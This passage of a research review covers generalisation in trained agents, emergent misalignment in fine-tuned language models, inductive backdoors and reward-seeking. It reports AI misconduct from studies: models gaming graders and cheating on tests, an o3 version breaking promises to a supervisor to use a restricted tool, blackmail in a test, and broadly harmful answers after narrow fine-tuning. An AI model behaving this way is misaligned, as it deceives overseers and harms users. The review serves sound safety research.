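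Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Brown and Young note that earlier research found a bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network they used. Langosco and colleagues' agents also used convolutional networks but mostly went for the object of the right colour. Which feature dominates must therefore depend on details such as how the objects appear in the image, not just on the type of network.

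Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end of training. When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first could also prevent the agent from learning about the second. Agents that already sought red objects and then trained on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than agents trained only on a red cross.

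### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's forecasting method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. Describe an object by a list φ with one entry for each of the four colours and six shapes. An entry is 1 if the object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Describe the agent by ten *latent values*, w. A table of numbers called the *saliency matrix*, S, converts these into the value of an object, v = φ · Sw.
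3. Convert values into choices. With objects A and B in the maze, the probability of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. A bonus for randomness, with strength τ, stops the goal's value from growing forever.
5. If there is a second stage, start it from the values of w at the end of the first.

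The diagonal entries of S control how strongly each feature affects learning. The off-diagonal entries let training on one feature change the value of another. For example, training on a cross can make rings less attractive.

Without a distractor, each training step moves w in the same direction, S^T φ, until the goal's value reaches 1/τ. A complete stage therefore gives

new w = old w + [(1/τ − φ · S(old w)) / |S^T φ|²] × S^T φ

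Geometrically, this is a *projection*. Of all the settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ, training reaches the one closest to where w started.

### Red first or cross first

A made-up example with two features, red and cross, shows how order can matter. Suppose S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 for red and 2 for cross, 1/τ = 5, and w starts at (0, 0).

Suppose the agent trains on a red cross. Then S^T φ is (1, 2) and its squared length is 5, so w moves to (1, 2). Multiplying by S gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 4. Although the two features always appeared together, the cross gets four times the value because its saliency affects both how fast its latent value grows and how much that value contributes to a choice.

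Now add a second goal, a red object whose shape we ignore:

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross only | 1 | 4 |
| Red object, then red cross | 5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red object | 5 | 4 |

In the second row, the first stage has raised the value of red to 5, so the red cross is worth 5 from the start of the second stage and the agent has nothing left to learn. If we ignore the effects of "ring" and "blue", this agent would reach the cross first less than 1% of the time in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross. The agent in the third row would do so about 27% of the time.

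Psychologists call the same effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned that a tone predicts food will learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

### How well the forecasts did

The full method has 57 adjustable numbers: the 55 entries of S that can differ from zero, τ, and a common starting value for w. Brown and Young fitted these to the measured preferences of many agents at once, then compared the method with simpler ones. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecast and the agents' behaviour, so lower numbers are better.

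| Method | Training sequences left out of the fit | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

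The last two columns are the most impressive because they cover kinds of training that were not used to fit the method. The method was fitted only on agents with one stage of training, yet it could predict a good deal about agents with two.

When fitted to all the agents, the method predicted which object an agent would reach more often and was right for 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy falls to 79.0% without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, so some of the method's success came from predicting when an agent would pursue anything at all.

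The full method's forecasts were far from perfect, with an error of 0.151 on all the agents. When Brown and Young instead fitted a separate value for every feature to each agent's own choices, the error was 0.125. With a separate value for every object, it was 0.092. The gap between the last two errors shows that an object's value is not just the sum of the values of its colour and shape.

### Order as a test of the Bayesian picture

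Changing the order of training can test the claim that training works like Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, and the product is the same in any order. If the learner treats the mazes as *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, then training on a red ring and then a red cross should have the same result as training on the cross first.

Persistence fits the Bayesian picture well, since a Bayesian doesn't discard old evidence. The method that used only the last stage also did much worse than the others. But order effects count against the Bayesian picture. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably, and agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

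A defender of the Bayesian picture could point out that agents partly choose their own data. An agent that already runs to red objects has different experiences in the second stage from one that doesn't, so the two training orders don't provide exactly the same evidence. Dropping exchangeability and supposing that the learner expects its goal to change over time is a weaker defence. Such a learner would normally give more weight to recent evidence, but a cross has only a weak effect in the second stage.

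On training sequences left out of the fit, the version that ignored order achieved 99% of the full method's improvement over equal probabilities, and 91% when fitted on one stage and tested on two. A forecaster who cares about average accuracy over many agents could therefore ignore order and lose very little, but might be badly wrong about an agent whose two goals share a feature. Brown and Young add that their model may not fully capture the effects of order, so these comparisons could understate those effects.

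### A bias measured from similar agents

The forecasts worked because Brown and Young had estimated the agents' inductive bias from about 82,000 measurements of the behavior of similar agents. They did not derive it from Kolmogorov complexity or any other universal measure of simplicity. In their fitted model, the feature strengths are 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a ring, 4.5 for red and 1.6 for black. It is hard to see how description lengths could have predicted that a cross would be a stronger feature than a ring, or by how much.

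A bias measured this way may not carry over to other systems. All the agents had the same network design, training algorithm and kind of maze, and none had more than two stages of training. Each training sequence was run with only one random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that this is a serious limitation, because the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. Some of the method's errors may therefore be due to chance, which no one could have predicted from a description of the training. The general patterns are more reliable because they are averages over many agents.

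The method also has to be given the right list of features. Colour and shape were enough here because Brown and Young built their objects from those two features and placed the goals at random. To predict whether a mouse will go to the cheese or the corner, they would have to add position as a feature and train enough similar mice to measure its strength.

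## How fine-tuned language models extend what they were taught

Brown and Young's agents started with random weights, but a language model has already been trained when fine-tuning begins. Developers first *pretrain* the model to predict an enormous amount of text, then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of example answers or with reinforcement learning. If fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating, pretraining determines its prior. Researchers can get some idea of this prior by teaching a model something narrow and checking what else changes.

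### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known case was discovered by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment* how the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This behavior is called *emergent misalignment*. *Nature* published the fine-tuning study in January 2026.

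*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes models trained on 6,000 examples. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced much broad misalignment. The researchers suggested that the stated reason matters because it explains the assistant's behaviour without malicious intent.

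A PAC guarantee would cover more coding requests from the same source. But a question such as "How do I make a quick buck?" has practically no chance of coming from that source, so the guarantee would hold whatever the model answered. "Write insecure code and otherwise behave well" and "behave badly everywhere" fit the 6,000 examples equally well, so something other than the data has to favour one of them, as with the cheese and the corner.

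### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made other datasets with the same effect, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Soligo's group then compared the broad solution with a narrow one that gives bad advice only on the training topic. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that the broad solution is much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution reaches low loss with a small change to the model, and a stable one keeps its loss low when disturbed. The post *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* adds that the broad solution consistently had the lower loss, even on the narrow training data.

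Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in a different way, by training a 32-billion-parameter model on the risky financial advice many times and varying how the step size changed during training. If the model from one run had a lower training loss than the model from another and also behaved much better on unrelated questions, it might have learned a narrower solution. They found no convincing example of this. Across several models and datasets, broad misalignment mostly got worse as the training loss fell.

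A simplicity-based explanation would be that "give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else". The free energy formula supports the same conclusion, since it favours solutions with low loss whose weights tolerate small changes. If the broad solution has lower loss and its weights tolerate larger changes, the formula should favour it at every sample size.

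But efficiency and stability were measured on finished solutions, so they partly restate what they are supposed to explain. The misaligned models had already shown that training reaches the broad solution more easily. The agreement between the two measures is new evidence, because they could have favored different solutions, but it doesn't show why the broad rule is efficient for this model. A pretrained network already distinguishes questions about money from questions about cooking, so limiting the rule to one topic might have added almost no complexity. A convincing simplicity account would measure how complex both rules are for the model before fine-tuning and correctly predict some cases in which the narrow one wins. Until then, the result is a measured inductive bias, much like Brown and Young's finding that a cross is a stronger feature than a ring.

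Nadaf tested whether a 14-billion-parameter model, before any harmful fine-tuning, had an unusually flat direction in its weights along which it could become misaligned. Along such a direction, the loss would rise more slowly than the square of the distance moved, and in singular learning theory the direction would add less than one half to the learning coefficient. The measured loss rose as the distance to the power 2.00, the ordinary value, and its curvature was about seven times that along random directions. This is evidence against a flat direction in the original model, but Nadaf did not measure the learning coefficients of the broad and narrow solutions.

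### Fine-tuning as a choice between characters

Another explanation is that fine-tuning changes the model's estimate of what kind of character the assistant is. Pretraining teaches the model to make such estimates, because the text includes the words of doctors, trolls, novelists and criminals, and predicting it well requires inferring what kind of person is writing. Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah called a version of this explanation the *persona selection model* in 2026.

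It has a natural Bayesian form. Suppose there are three possible characters:

- a helpful assistant
- a malicious one that behaves badly everywhere, with a prior probability of one in a million
- a narrow one that writes insecure code but is otherwise helpful, with a prior probability of one in a billion

Suppose also that the malicious and narrow characters are each four times as likely as the helpful one to produce each example of unrequested insecure code. Since 4^10 is about a million, ten examples make the malicious and helpful characters roughly equally probable, and ten more make the malicious one about a million times as probable as the helpful one. The odds between the malicious and narrow characters stay at 1,000 to 1, because both write the same code. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the examples hardly change the odds.

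The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the account explains both the broad change and the control. By the same calculation, the malicious character should be almost certain after 6,000 examples, yet the real models misbehaved in at most a fifth of their answers. Either the characters that training favours misbehave only occasionally, or training shifts the probabilities much less than Bayes' rule would.

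*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) lists the persona selection model among seven possible reasons why deleting bad examples from fine-tuning data often fails to remove a bad trait. Engels and Nanda studied Google's Gemini models, which had learned from answers written by an earlier "teacher" model. For some sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher removed a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda attribute this to surprising transfer from the teacher. The result would also make sense if the model were inferring a character, because new answers can provide evidence against the old character, while deleted examples provide no evidence.

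### Testing the character account

The account makes at least four predictions that could turn out false:

1. The link between bad behaviour on different topics exists before fine-tuning.
2. Bad examples from several topics produce more broad misalignment than the same number from one topic, because they are harder to attribute to a narrow character.
3. The apparent intent behind an answer matters even when the answer itself stays the same.
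4. If the character is malicious everywhere, its misbehaviour doesn't depend much on how closely a question resembles the training data.

Nadaf's experiments support the first two. Nadaf gave the 14-billion-parameter model the same answers after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The difference in the model's internal values gave a few directions for each of four topics, and the directions for different topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would. Blocking the shared directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the shared pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without fine-tuning. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four topics also increased broad misalignment.

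However, blocking those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that this model uses the same directions for both the narrow and the broad behaviour, but not that it could have learned the narrow one without the broad one.

The evidence on intent is mixed. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version did, but a step on harmless chat pushed it further than either. After training, the educational models gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for the insecure-code models. Betley and colleagues' contrast did not appear in this smaller model's answers, and may have reversed.

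The fourth prediction does worst. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the model's internal representations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 ordinary user prompts lay from the harmful training data. Fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

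For comparison, Li and colleagues told four of the original models to act evil. The average correlation with distance was then only −0.08, which they take as evidence that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 to +0.69. In the model at −0.66, the instruction to act evil produced nearly the same pattern as fine-tuning on insecure code.

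Their other results are harder to reconcile with a single malicious character. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same reduced broad misalignment by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues also took the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model's rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4% to 15%. If both models had adopted the same character, removing that direction should have lowered the rate.

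### Characters that appear only in some contexts

A defender of the account could reply that a character may be malicious in some contexts and helpful in others. Dubiński and colleagues found many models like this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they told it to write its answers as text inside Python code, the rate was 25%.

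This is roughly what a Bayesian would expect. An assistant that was malicious everywhere would be very unlikely to produce the helpful conversations, so they are strong evidence against that character and make one that is malicious only around code more probable. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes for other dishes. The model's answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

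The same group had earlier reported a similar result in "Weird generalization and inductive backdoors". They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The questions for these answers all asked for a distinctive format, while another 3,000 ordinary training examples did not. When asked for that format, the trained model acted like Hitler and was broadly misaligned. Otherwise, it called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally. Liking Wagner is very weak evidence that someone is Hitler, but 90 such clues together are strong evidence, so the result looks a lot like inference about a character.

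Other results fit less well. Dubiński and colleagues returned to the educational control and added a note to each test question saying that the answer was for a class and would contain no deliberate errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. The innocent explanation had therefore not fully prevented the broad lesson. (GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.)

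They also retrained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler data with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This technique, *inoculation prompting*, explains the odd behaviour in the prompt in the hope that it won't generalize. At test time, the models rarely called themselves Hitler without an instruction and nearly always did with the original one. But many also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If they had relied only on the instruction's meaning, this should have had the opposite effect, so they seem to have responded partly to the wording.

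Because the account allows characters to depend on context, it can fit almost any result. It permits a character that is malicious near code, in fish-related conversations and after certain phrases as readily as any other. To refute the account, researchers would need a list of characters with prior weights measured before fine-tuning, which nobody has, and a failed forecast based on it. The best forecasts so far, including those from Li and colleagues' distances, don't need such a list. Zhang and colleagues also did without one when they predicted how harmful a model's answers would be after fine-tuning from its internal response to each question beforehand, which explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions.

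### Learning to please the grader

Through reinforcement learning, a language model can learn the proxy goal of doing whatever the grader rewards, a goal that a maze-running mouse could hardly represent. The *grader* is the process that scores the model's answers. If the grader always rewards the intended behaviour, a model with this goal behaves exactly like one with the intended goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what the model believes about the grader:

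1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and company memos, which state that the grader rewards one behaviour and that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same tasks, and compare how often each follows the grader's supposed preference.

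The experiments put the claims in training documents because a model might recognize a claim in its prompt as a test. They need two opposed authorities because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each copy had been trained to please. An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. The measured preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the stronger cheater and much less in the weaker one, which matched Redwood's impression of them.

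The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when, according to its documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's preference for the grader also tended to grow across 14 sets of coding tasks that tested neutral matters of style, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little.

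As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break far fewer promises, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. The trend also may not hold in other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The method also cannot show why a model follows the grader. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants to avoid modification would both respond to the documents, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself.

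### How a trait spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe such changes with the *Price equation* from evolutionary biology. Training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by some factor, and

change in a trait's average level = covariance between the trait and that factor

A trait can therefore spread even if it isn't rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. In the language models they tested, the equation's estimates closely matched the observed changes.

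Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training multiplies each kind of attempt in proportion to its success rate, the 10% becomes 11.8% after one round and about 81% after 20. The calculation is Bayes' rule with the success rate in place of the probability of the data under a hypothesis. But a strategy gains weight by earning reward, for whatever reason, rather than by predicting the data well, as a hypothesis does in Bayesian induction.

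The smooth growth in this example does not occur when a strategy is rare. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on games played by a Bayesian player, so they knew the exact prior. The models at first hedged between actions as the player did, then became decisive under reinforcement learning. When the right action was rare, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The odds of learning it depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, and about 35 such groups gave an even chance. If an action wins in one group out of 100, a forecaster should therefore expect the model to need about 3,500 groups for an even chance of learning it.

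### Varied training and general strategies

Designers often hope that more varied training will teach the intended goal. If enough mazes have the cheese outside the corner, running to the corner no longer reliably earns reward. Similarly, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI use reinforcement learning on realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields to train traits such as truthfulness and fairness. They study whether these traits extend to situations outside the training.

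More varied training may also make reward-seeking more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a simpler toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can likewise make reward-seeking dominant after training, however rare it is at the start.

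A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a local trick becomes 1.3 times as common with each round of training in its own environment, while a general strategy becomes 1.2 times as common with each round in any environment. The general strategy starts out one-millionth as common as each trick. After 100 rounds in a single environment, the trick is still billions of times as common as the general strategy. If the 100 rounds are divided equally among ten environments, each trick grows for only ten rounds, and the general strategy ends up about six times as common as any of them.

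Doing what the designers intend is a general strategy, as is reward-seeking. Variety should therefore favor the intended behavior over tricks such as running to the corner, as the designers hope, but it won't necessarily favor it over reward-seeking. Intended behavior and reward-seeking earn the same reward wherever the grader is right, so their relative share depends on how common each was at first and how easily each transfers. Where the grader makes mistakes that a model can predict, reward-seeking earns more.

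The guarantees from wider coverage do not remove this difficulty, because they require a correct reward in every kind of deployment situation. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to generalize worst in situations without a grader, and reinforcement learning cannot train a model in those situations because it needs something to assign the reward.
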